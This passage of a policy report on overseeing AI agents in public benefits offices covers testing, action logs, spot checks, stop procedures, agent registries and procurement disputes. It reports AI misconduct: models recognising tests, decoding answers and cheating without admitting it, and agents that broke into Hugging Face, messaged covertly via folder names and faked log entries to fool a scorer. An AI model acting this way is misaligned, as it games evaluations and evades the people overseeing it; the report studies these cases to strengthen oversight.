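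Running both models means that the office pays for two, and that the new model's provider receives the personal data of thousands of applicants before the office has decided to use it. The comparison also misses cases that both models get wrong. The models can take different steps and still produce identical drafts, so a program should compare their tool calls as well.

Adding a tool requires a different test, because the old version of the agent can't use it. For the case-closing tool, the office could prepare 50 applications that the agent should not close, including some with late documents and an instruction to hurry. It should run the agent on each application several times.

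### Small offices and agents that recognise a test

Seventy hours is almost two weeks' work for one employee. An office with eight caseworkers might manage that once a year, but a small town with only two would struggle, especially if it used several agents. In 2026, Anthropic announced retirement dates for six models. A product that uses one model to read documents and another to draft letters can be forced to replace a model twice in a year, besides the contractor's own edits.

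Even an office with enough staff may get misleading results, because models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (its report on how it tested the model) describes more signs that the model can tell when it is being tested, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The same model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results. That score may be entirely deserved, but a buyer can't rule out that the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

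MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. An office should therefore keep its test cases off the internet and replace them regularly. It should also check the action record rather than rely on the agent's own account of whether it followed the rules. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

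Test cases should look like real work. An applicant called "Test Person" with a round-number income makes the test easy to recognise. It is much better to use old applications whose correct results the office already knows, with the personal details changed, and mix them in with the day's work. But mistakes can do more damage when tests are more realistic. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online in another UK evaluation. The office should block outgoing post and any changes to real records for the test cases, even if this makes them slightly easier to recognise.

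Keeping tests secret makes failures harder for a contractor to fix, but publishing them soon lets companies train their models to pass. The March draft offered a workable compromise in which the government could keep its test cases secret but give the contractor the results to help it fix problems. The office could go further by giving the contractor each failed case and writing a new one to replace it.

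### Sharing the tests

Offices that use the same product can share some of the testing. Suppose 50 municipalities use the benefits agent and each checks 500 drafts at ten minutes apiece. Together they would spend almost 4,200 hours on every new model. If one shared team checked the 500 drafts and each municipality checked only 50 of its own, the total would be 500 hours, and each municipality would spend about eight hours instead of 83.

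A shared team could also afford specialists to write convincing test cases and study the agent's steps. It would have more influence over the contractor, which can ignore a complaint from one town more easily than a failed test that 50 customers know about. The GovAI Coalition already shares forms among local governments and would be well placed to organise this. In New York, the planned Office of Algorithmic Accountability could do the testing for the city's agencies, though six employees could not test many agents every time a model changed.

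The UK's AI Security Institute already tests leading models, and NIST, the US standards institute, has studied how models cheat in evaluations. Cities could use such results to rule out a bad model before starting a trial, but they should check how the testers counted cheating. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of the records it examined from one set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 33.0 percent in his own study.

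National tests of a model can't replace tests of a configured agent, and a shared test of the benefits agent can't cover every municipality's version. Each municipality should use its own 50 cases to test what is specific to its version, such as local benefit rules and permissions. If the municipality has connected the case-closing tool, some of those cases should be applications that the agent must leave open.

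## Recording and stopping an agent's actions in operation

Even a good test covers only a few hundred cases, while the benefits agent handles about 50 real applications an hour. If it starts opening the wrong income records on a Monday, the city's register will still accurately describe what the agent is allowed to do. The contract may let the office withhold payment, but only after someone finds the fault. A duty to report problems within 72 hours, like the one in GSA's clause, doesn't help until the contractor notices them, and in three working days the agent would handle another 1,200 applications.

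To catch the fault on Monday, the office needs to give each agent an identity and narrow permissions, keep and check a record of its actions, require approval before serious actions, and have a procedure for stopping the agent, which employees have practised.

### An account for each agent

An agent that logs in with a caseworker's password can open everything the caseworker can. GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI* quotes Christopher Clark, the US Marine Corps' AI lead, on marines who build tools that go through their email: "The agent has access to everything the Marine has access to." When an agent and a caseworker share a password, an investigator also can't tell from the record which of them ran a search. If the agent has its own account, the office can give it less access than any employee has and disable the account without locking anyone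 out.

An agency can give an agent access to a system and still restrict what it does there. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reports that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, is building controls that could bar officers' agents from deleting files or emailing outsiders, and could limit the number of recipients. These controls stay in place when an agency replaces one company's AI with another's. The benefits office could let its agent search only for people named in an open application, and cap its letters at 60 an hour. The cap would limit the damage if a fault made the agent write to every resident in the city, though it wouldn't prevent a wrong letter.

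Permissions can't prevent every mistake, because the agent must open income records to do its job and will sometimes open the wrong one. The office can discover this only from the action record. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that the organisation running an agent and the providers of its tools both keep logs. For example, if the agent's log had 800 searches of the income database for a day and the database's own log had 812, someone should find out what the other 12 were.

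### What a spot check finds

If one in 1,000 of the agent's actions is improper, or about ten a day, an employee who checks 100 random actions has only a 9.5 percent chance of finding at least one improper action (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

| Actions checked | Time at half a minute each | Chance of finding at least one improper action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 minutes | 9.5% |
| 500 | Just over 4 hours | 39% |
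| 1,000 | Just over 8 hours | 63% |
| 2,995 | 25 hours | 95% |

An office that checked 100 actions a day would take ten working days, on average, to find its first improper one. By then the agent would have taken about 100 improper actions. These figures also depend on the employee recognising every improper action she checks. A wrong income record looks much like the right one, and if she missed half of the improper actions, her chance of finding one in 100 checks would fall to about 5 percent.

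The office could limit its checks to letters and changes to case files. Suppose these make up five of the 25 actions on each application, or 2,000 a day. If all ten of the day's improper actions were among them, 100 checks would have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one, and about 600 checks, or five hours' work, would have a 95 percent chance. But if improper actions were just as common in lookups, only about two of the ten would be letters or changes, and 100 checks would still have a 9.5 percent chance.

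The narrower check is still worthwhile because it looks for the mistakes most likely to hurt an applicant. Caseworkers already read the decision letters, so the extra time should go to case notes and requests for documents. But if the agent looked up an applicant's neighbour and nothing about the neighbour reached the case file, the employee would never see the lookup.

Software can check all 10,000 actions against simple rules, such as a ban on income searches for anyone outside an open application. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes real-time monitoring as most suitable for clear rules like this. But if the software caught all ten improper actions and also flagged 1 percent of the proper ones, employees would get about 110 alarms a day, 100 of them false. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take almost four hours, and employees who see ten false alarms for every real one may start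 dismissing them unread. The office should therefore start with a few precise rules and use random checks to find mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for.

### Approving actions and stopping the agent

The benefits agent already needs approval for letters that grant, refuse or change a benefit. The office could also hold unusual actions, such as sending a letter to an address outside the population register or opening ten income records for one application. Banks do something similar when they suspend an account over a suspicious payment.

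Each new approval takes time from the others, and caseworkers have only about ten minutes for each decision letter. A second AI model could do some of the reviewing. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a model can review any tool call that needs extra permissions, then block it or ask the user. This review is useful, but the reviewing model can make mistakes too, so an employee should still approve refusals.

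To stop the agent, the duty manager has to prevent it from taking new cases, cancel letters waiting in the post queue, disable its account and find the half-finished applications. She also has to stop any other agents it has started, but *Visibility into AI Agents* warned in 2024 that there was no established way to tell when an agent had created another.

The office should practise stopping the agent, preferably without warning the contractor. It could do this on an ordinary afternoon, then check the logs of the letter system and income database for the time of the agent's last action. The agent makes about 21 tool calls a minute, so a stop that took ten minutes would allow about 200 more. The office also has to decide who may stop the agent when the duty manager is away, and which alarms justify stopping it. Without a clear rule, an employee may hesitate because stopping the agent leaves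 colleagues with hundreds of applications.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of them impossible, to measure their abilities. Some safeguards were switched off, and the agents were not meant to have internet access.

METR, which evaluates AI models, describes what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July an agent assigned an impossible exercise set up a message board inside a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI's scoring program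 worked so that they could trick it.

The agents wrote their messages as folder names, which required only the permissions they needed to install software, so narrow permissions would not have prevented the message board. The agents did later exploit security flaws to reach the internet and Hugging Face's servers.

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI employees to suspicious activity. They traced it to an earlier run of the same exercises, in which agents were already using the store to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July after finding that an intruder had gained administrator access, and resumed the exercises two days later. It did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks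 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

No government was buying these agents, but the incident is a good test of what each oversight tool could have revealed.

| Fact | Register entry | Contract | Action record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested agents with safeguards off | Yes, if the form asked | Could require disclosure | Probably |
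| Until early July, many agents shared one login | Only if the form asked about accounts | Could forbid it | Yes, but the login alone would not identify the agent |
| Agents exchanged messages through folder names | No | Could forbid it but not detect it | Yes, if someone looked at the store's own log |
| Employees let the run continue after the alert | No | Could require them to report the alert | Only if it included their decisions |
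| Some agents faked parts of their record | No | No | Only by comparison with another log |

The action record does best, but OpenAI employees saw evidence of the message board in June and the break-in still happened. A benefits office with a perfect log could also fail to act in time on what it shows. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that offices could copy. If the responsible teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The benefits agent would handle about 25 applications in that time, compared with 2,000 if the office took a working week to react.

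The faked records show why relying on one log is risky. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it reviewed, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The fakes it found were small experiments aimed at fooling the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive, which is hard to reconcile with METR's account of altered outputs in the transcripts it received. A benefits office can avoid depending on either account by keeping the database's log on a computer that the agent can't change.

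Investigating took a lot of work even with good access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors and often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. METR estimates that this analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and METR and OpenAI agreed on its seven questions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says the text indicates any important removals.

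A city could not afford such an investigation, but it could make its own investigations much easier by recording each action's time, tool, case number, record opened and result in separate columns. An auditor could then search a year's 2.5 million actions with ordinary software.

The comparison with a benefits agent is limited because one model involved was an unreleased research model and the exercises rewarded hacking. OpenAI later found in an experiment that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to break into systems more than a hundredfold. A benefits office is also much more likely to face incorrect letters than a coordinated attack. Still, shared logins and ignored alarms are common in any office.

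OpenAI now relies heavily on AI monitors that read the reasoning its agents write as they work. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An office can use written reasoning as an extra source of alarms, but it also needs alarms that work from the tool calls alone.

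### Registers of running agents

The Dutch and New York registers describe systems, but several researchers and governments also want to identify agents while they are running. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his co-authors have developed this idea in several papers. One of them, *Visibility into AI Agents*, proposes attaching an identifier to an agent's actions and linking it to an "agent card", which could list the agent's tools, permissions and goals, the companies and user behind it, and earlier incidents.

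*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each running copy of a system, such as a single chat session, just as each aeroplane of the same model has its own registration. According to the paper, identifiers are most justified when a system makes financial transactions or contacts real people. The benefits agent qualifies because it writes to applicants. Its 100,000 copies a year would be too many for a public register to handle, but the office could print a short number on each letter. If a resident phoned and gave that number, the office could go straight to the right action record.

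According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), identifiers could link an agent to other agents it starts and help people respond to incidents, but attackers could steal them or use them to target particular agents and users. A fraudster could also copy a real identifier onto a fake letter asking for bank details. A resident should be able to use the identifier to contact the office, but should not treat it as proof that a letter is genuine.

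An identifier that only the city understands is enough for the benefits agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls this a local identifier and contrasts it with a global one, which works anywhere on the internet. The city would need global identifiers if residents sent their own agents to deal with the benefits office, since it would have to know whose agent was asking about whose income. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a worldwide directory that lists agents' capabilities, security policies and contact details, and uses digital certificates to verify their identities.

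A certificate can identify the agent making a request without identifying who is responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore proposes linking each registered agent to a legally responsible person or organisation and to the documents that define its authority. The paper describes the EU's registration requirement for certain high-risk AI as a first step, but that register records only that a system exists and who provides it, so a resident could not use it to find out what an agent did on a particular day.

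Governments are beginning to build registries of the agents they use. Singapore's GovTech is developing one for agents used by the country's 150,000 public officers, which will track who owns each agent and what it does. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that this registry was still in development in November. A member of parliament had proposed a national registry where anyone dealing with an agent could verify its identity and mandate. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aims but said the government would assess whether such a registry might eventually be needed. She said China, the US and Estonia were also exploring trusted identities for agents.

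| Scheme | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Singapore's internal registry of government agents | In development |
| US Marine Corps registry of agents | Planned, with the aim of using it by the end of 2026 |
| Singapore's checks on an agent's identity and authority before financial transactions | In development with banks and AI companies |
| Use of the internet's naming system to identify agents | Singapore is exploring it with Google, Cloudflare and others |
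| Singapore's national registry of agents | Proposed, not adopted |
| Agent cards, identifiers for running copies and a worldwide directory | Proposed by researchers |

None of the government schemes offers much evidence yet that a registry catches mistakes. The schemes will also have to handle large numbers of agents. Synapxe's *Singapore Empowers Public Healthcare Professionals with Sector-Wide Agentic AI Platform* reports that users created more than 12,000 agents across public healthcare in just over two months. An official who spent ten minutes registering each one would need 2,000 hours. A registry on that scale has to add entries automatically, and Singapore's healthcare platform would be a good place to do this because users create the agents there.

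The Marine Corps hopes its registry will also reduce the number of agents. This is sensible because an unused agent may still have access to someone's mailbox. A city could automatically suspend any agent that has been idle for 60 days or whose owner has left.

Incident databases would record failures rather than agents. Public ones already exist, including the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports. Journalists are unlikely to write about 12 misdirected letters in a small town, even though 49 other municipalities might use the same agent. A database for public buyers would therefore need reports from the offices using the agents, including the product, model version, tools involved and number of people affected.

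METR wants investigations of serious incidents to cover much more. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it would ask which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether its training had encouraged the behaviour. A benefits office can't answer the last question because only the model provider has the training records. It should still report what it knows, because ten offices reporting the same unexplained fault have a stronger case for demanding answers from the provider than one office does.

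### Who may see the records

The August guidance from the National Archives fits chatbots better than agents. Using AI does not by itself create a federal record under the guidance. To decide whether AI material is a record, officials should consider whether the agency relied on it in a decision, used it for official business, shared it or put it into agency systems. The guidance lists five common uses: answering research questions, summarising documents, writing drafts, summarising meetings and revising text. None of these involves the AI acting through other software. The Archives expects uses to change and may issue more guidance.

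This approach is reasonable for chatbots. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the government's shared AI deals had more than 3.4 million users in May. Keeping every question they typed would produce a huge collection of half-formed ideas and personal data that hardly anyone would need.

An agent's log may be the only evidence of how a decision came about. Under the National Archives' guidance, keeping an audit trail inside an AI system does not make it a federal record, but using the trail in an investigation does. Suppose a federal agency used an AI agent to handle benefits applications and left the log on a contractor's computers. An official could argue that the log was not yet a federal record, and the contractor might delete it before an applicant appealed.

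An agency might soon delete a log even if it counts as a record. Agencies are allowed to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An official who put the agent's searches in this category could keep the refusal letter and delete the line showing that the agent had found two people with the same name. That would be a poor reading of the guidance, which also requires agencies' policies to protect the legal and financial rights of people affected. The agency should copy the action record into the case file every night and keep it at least until the deadline for appeals has passed.

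Fischer points out in *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* that the guidance leaves privacy to other rules. GAO reports gaps in those rules in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and calls on OMB to address them. The problem is serious for the benefits agent because its log would reveal the incomes and households of thousands of people. The log would also show how long each caseworker spent on each letter, which a manager might use to discipline someone for being slow.

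*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests varying both the detail that people can see and the number of records they can open. The benefits office could divide access like this:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Every action on her own case, without other people's personal details |
| Caseworker | Full records of the cases she handles |
| City auditor | Any case, with a log of the auditor's own searches |
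| Contractor's engineers | Actions and error messages without personal data |
| Public | Monthly numbers of applications, blocked actions, confirmed mistakes and stops |

The applicant with the shared name is a difficult case. Her log should not reveal the other woman's address or earnings, but it must show that the agent found two matches and opened the other woman's record. If the office removed the whole line to protect that woman, it would also hide its own mistake.

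Journalists will sometimes need more than monthly totals, for example to check whether the agent's mistakes mostly affect people with foreign names. Removing names from individual cases may not protect people's privacy in a small town, where neighbours could recognise a family with six children and a bakery. The office could instead let an auditor run the journalist's analysis on the full records and publish the result, leaving out groups so small that readers could identify someone.

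Freedom-of-information requests will test these limits. *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the US Army has already issued guidance on making its AI tools comply with the Freedom of Information Act. An office that plans for such requests can store personal details in separate columns and remove them with a program. If the agent's log is one long text, an employee may have to black out names by hand, and the office will be tempted to refuse the request to avoid the work.

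## Limits of the public buyer's power

The benefits office can get approval holds, full logs and a way to stop the agent only if it wants those controls and has the bargaining power to insist on them. A small town may want them but lack that power. A powerful buyer may want fewer limits than the vendor does, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the company's Claude models.

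### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The dates up to early March come from a court opinion reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

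| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
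| Late March | A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocks the "supply chain risk" label |
| 27 August | The same judge permanently blocks it |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a second label, which rests on a different law |

The government responded by ordering all federal agencies, not just the Pentagon, to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the government also removed the company from GSA's main catalogue of contracts, and that no American company had received such a label before.

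The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it uses its tools in a national security emergency, S&P Global reports. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September opinion, found that the Pentagon also "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing authorised work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way because he feared that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to Built In, the company calls its safety policies essential protections, not political statements, and says it is open to national security work under enforceable safeguards.

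The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the government could choose not to use Anthropic's products, according to DW. She objected that it seemed to be punishing the company for criticising it in public. In August she ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds, MeriTalk reports. Fortune (2026) quotes her finding that the government may not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". The ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to keep buying its products.

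The Washington court's 2–1 ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in Pentagon work, so Anthropic is still subject to one label despite having won against the other. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review, and the government was expected to appeal the August decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

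Removal also took longer than planned. The 180-day period ended on 2 September, but a government lawyer said the Pentagon intended to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The March injunction may explain some of the delay. Still, if one of the world's largest buyers needs almost seven months to replace a supplier, a benefits office should not assume that it can replace one quickly.

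### A licence for "any lawful Government purpose"

GSA published the first full draft of its AI clause on 6 March, the day of the Pentagon's removal order. The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It also barred the system from refusing "to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies".

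Baker Botts argues that GSA was turning the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every AI vendor, and the clause's wording supports that reading. But GSA had circulated early text of the clause in January, before the talks with Anthropic collapsed, so it was probably not a reaction to Anthropic's refusal. More likely, the same policy produced both the clause and the Pentagon's demand.

GSA specified that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A model that had learned in training to refuse a request could therefore go on refusing it. The ban was aimed at what companies add after training, such as filters, written instructions and rules on permitted uses.

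The ban would have extended further for agents than its wording suggests, because the draft counted an agent's actions as data outputs. Suppose the contractor supplies the benefits agent with a rule against sending refusal letters without an employee's approval. A manager with a backlog orders the agent to send 2,000 refusal letters overnight. If the rule is the contractor's own policy and not a term of the contract, the manager could argue that the agent must not refuse the order. The contractor would then have to choose between removing a sensible safeguard and breaching the clause.

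GSA had dropped both terms by June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the new licence covered only the purposes set out in the contract or order, and only the product's commercially available features. The law firm attributes the revision to industry criticism, some of it aimed at the unlimited licence. PSC welcomed the narrower version.

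Vendors had practical objections as well as principled ones. Baker Botts points out that providers often make a model refuse questions it cannot answer reliably, so a ban on refusals could conflict with the same draft's demand for truthful answers. A company that sold the same product in Europe might have to remove safeguards for the federal government that the EU's AI Act required for European customers. A company that earns little from federal sales could stop selling to the government, which would then have to buy from weaker suppliers.

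Like the March draft, the final clause overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and click-through terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But the final clause doesn't ban refusals, so a vendor's rule against surveillance would probably not conflict with it. An agency can still negotiate "any lawful use" wording into a particular contract, as Hegseth told the Pentagon to do.

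### Who should set the limits

The case for leaving these decisions to elected government rests on accountability. Voters can remove a government and courts can overturn its decisions, but residents have no say in who runs an AI company, and the company can change its policies at any time. If the model provider behind the benefits agent decides that nobody may use its models in decisions on benefits, the office loses its agent even though it has broken no law and has the council's support. Katsas's concern about a supplier altering the model also applies, since any office that uses a model on another company's computers depends on a company that can change it.

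The case for limits set by vendors is that a lawful use can still be harmful. Some protections against surveillance have always been practical, because reading millions of people's messages took more employees than any agency had. Agents could remove that obstacle without any change in the law. Governments can also cause the harm, as the Dutch tax authorities did in the childcare affair. A provider that has tested its model may know before the buyer does that the model is unfit for a task.

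The limits vendors set on the use of their models are not very dependable, however. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security customers, and a competitor may accept work that Anthropic turns down. A company may also be unable to tell whether a customer is respecting the limits, because it may not be able to see how its model is used inside a classified system.

For ordinary public services, the elected body has a better claim than the vendor to decide what an agent may do, provided it sets its limits in public. A council that wants an agent to do something the vendor forbids should be able to name the task and explain why the law allows it. Jenner & Block advised contractors to record each time a model declined a relevant government request. The benefits office could keep a similar record and negotiate over the refusals that get in its way, instead of demanding that the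 vendor remove every limit. Its register entry should then list the limits the office asked the vendor to lift.

That answer is much weaker for secret uses. If residents can't learn what limits an agency has set for itself, they can't judge whether it needs the vendor's limits as well. Courts and legislators may still be able to check, but they see little of what an AI agent does from day to day.

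### Political content as a contract term

The government also tried to influence the output of AI models. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and GSA turned these principles into duties for contractors. The terms became stricter in June and much weaker in October.

| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
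| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | Ensure that it does | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideology | No manipulation of answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example | Same ban, without the example | Ban removed |
| Liability for the cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, for breaching the principles | Reasonable costs, up to a cap that the contracting officer sets | At most 25% of the affected order |

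Supporters of such terms reasonably start from the view that public money should not pay for software that slants its answers, and that a resident who dislikes a benefits office's politics can't apply to a different one. Even Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias". The accuracy requirements are also useful. New York's MyCity chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and a duty to make reasonable efforts at factual answers would have given the city grounds to complain.

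The problem is deciding what counts as ideological. Baker Botts objected that the March draft provided no standard, and that GSA could test a model with undisclosed questions, find it biased and suspend it before the vendor saw the results. The June draft improved on this a little by requiring GSA to disclose its tests if it cited bias to justify an adverse action.

The firm also warned that officials might treat a company's tests for discrimination as forbidden ideology, even though some state laws require deployers to avoid discrimination. Someone has to compare results between groups to find out whether the benefits office's agent wrongly refuses more applicants with foreign names. Under the March wording, a cautious contractor might have dropped that comparison, and the office would have lost one of its best ways to find unfair refusals.

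Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the October cuts and said they reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, even though the clause no longer lists them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials could still use the accuracy wording to pressure a vendor politically, but less easily than before. McSherry worries that an agency might call a view it dislikes "ideological" and refuse to work with the company.

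The final terms are a better compromise than either draft, but they have little to do with the main risks of agents. The benefits agent could write perfectly neutral letters and still base them on the wrong person's income.

### Buyers that are exempt or too small to bargain

The most powerful public buyers often have the fewest obligations to the public. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies file no federal inventory of their AI uses, and OMB's memos do not apply to national security systems. Police tools can also be missing from inventories. New York's state AI inventory, for example, does not include the state police.

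Some of this secrecy is justified, but an exemption for a whole agency also covers routine work. A Pentagon AI agent that processes travel claims needs no more secrecy than one at the transport department, yet only the transport department has to list its agent. It would be better to exempt particular systems and let an inspector with the right clearance read the withheld entries.

The exemptions also explain why the dispute over Claude matters beyond one contract. The public can't learn from a register whether an exempt agency uses an agent for surveillance, so a vendor's refusal to allow that use may be one of the few limits set by anyone outside government. But a company that wants the next contract has a reason to give way, which is an argument for better supervision of exempt agencies.

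Small cities have public duties but little power to pass them on to vendors. Even federal contractors usually have to accept a model provider's standard terms, and a town that buys from such a contractor is one step further from the provider.

Even a large public buyer has limited bargaining power. GSA represents federal agencies across the country, but companies warned that they might seek government work outside its contracts if it kept the June terms (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then softened several of those terms, and a town of 20,000 people negotiating alone can't expect a better result.

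Towns have more influence if they buy together. If a contractor has 50 municipal customers that each pay the same amount, losing one costs it 2 percent of that income, and losing 20 costs it 40 percent. Some US cities may also be able to use federal terms directly, since federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology through GSA's catalogue. But terms written elsewhere reflect somebody else's priorities, and a town that uses them would still have to add its own terms on permissions and approvals.

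If bargaining fails, the town can still decide which permissions to grant the agent. It can block the agent's access to its letter system without the vendor's agreement. It can also decline to buy, though that is harder if the agent comes built into its current casework software.

### Agents that private firms run

Public registers and purchasing rules do not cover an agent that a landlord uses to choose tenants or an employer uses to reject applicants. Governments can regulate such agents only through general law. New York City tried this for hiring with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, with discouraging results.

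The law covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits measure only whether outcomes differ by race and gender. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, for the two years to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. His auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department enforcing the law had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller made 13 recommendations and called the current enforcement "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews,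 according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The auditors called these cases potential violations, so some employers may have had a good explanation, but a few doubtful cases could not explain a gap of 17 to one. The department had particular trouble when employers ignored the law and did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints could not make up for this, because applicants who don't know that software screened them would not know to complain.

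Earlier research had pointed to the same problem. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study of 267 employers that found 14 published audits and 12 notices. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) looked for every audit from the law's first 16 months and, with considerable difficulty, found 116. These figures can't be used to calculate a rate of violations, because outsiders don't know how many of the employers that published nothing use such a tool.

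Most of the audits in the first study showed no bias above the usual federal rule of thumb, but the researchers suspected that employers published good results and held back bad ones. A lawyer might well advise a company that a fine for not publishing is less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. A city that makes vendors disclose test results should expect them to have the same incentive, and should ask for every test they ran.

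According to Fisher Phillips, an employer can also escape the law by having a human manager play the predominant role in the decision. This test resembles the federal argument over whether an agent's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, and agents make it just as hard to apply. A hiring agent might read 800 applications, write to 60 people and book 12 interviews. If the manager then chooses one of the 12, the company can say that a human made the decision.

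The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The most useful change would be for the department to contact employers itself. It could pick companies at random, ask which products handle their applications and compare the answers with the vendors' customer lists. Random checks would cost more than waiting for complaints, but they could find employers who have published nothing.

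### The EU's public database

The EU's AI Act combines a compulsory register with legal duties for private companies. Providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, must enter them in an EU database that anyone can search. Public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf must also register their use of high-risk systems. If the provider hasn't registered a system, the authority must not use it.

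The duty therefore covers a firm that uses an agent to process applications under contract to a city, whereas OMB's purchasing memo would not. A private employer does not have to register its use of an agent, so the database could show that a hiring agent was on the market but not which companies had used it to reject applicants.

These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the rules for high-risk AI (European Parliament, 2026). The amendments were in force by late July 2026, days before the original start date of 2 August, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products.

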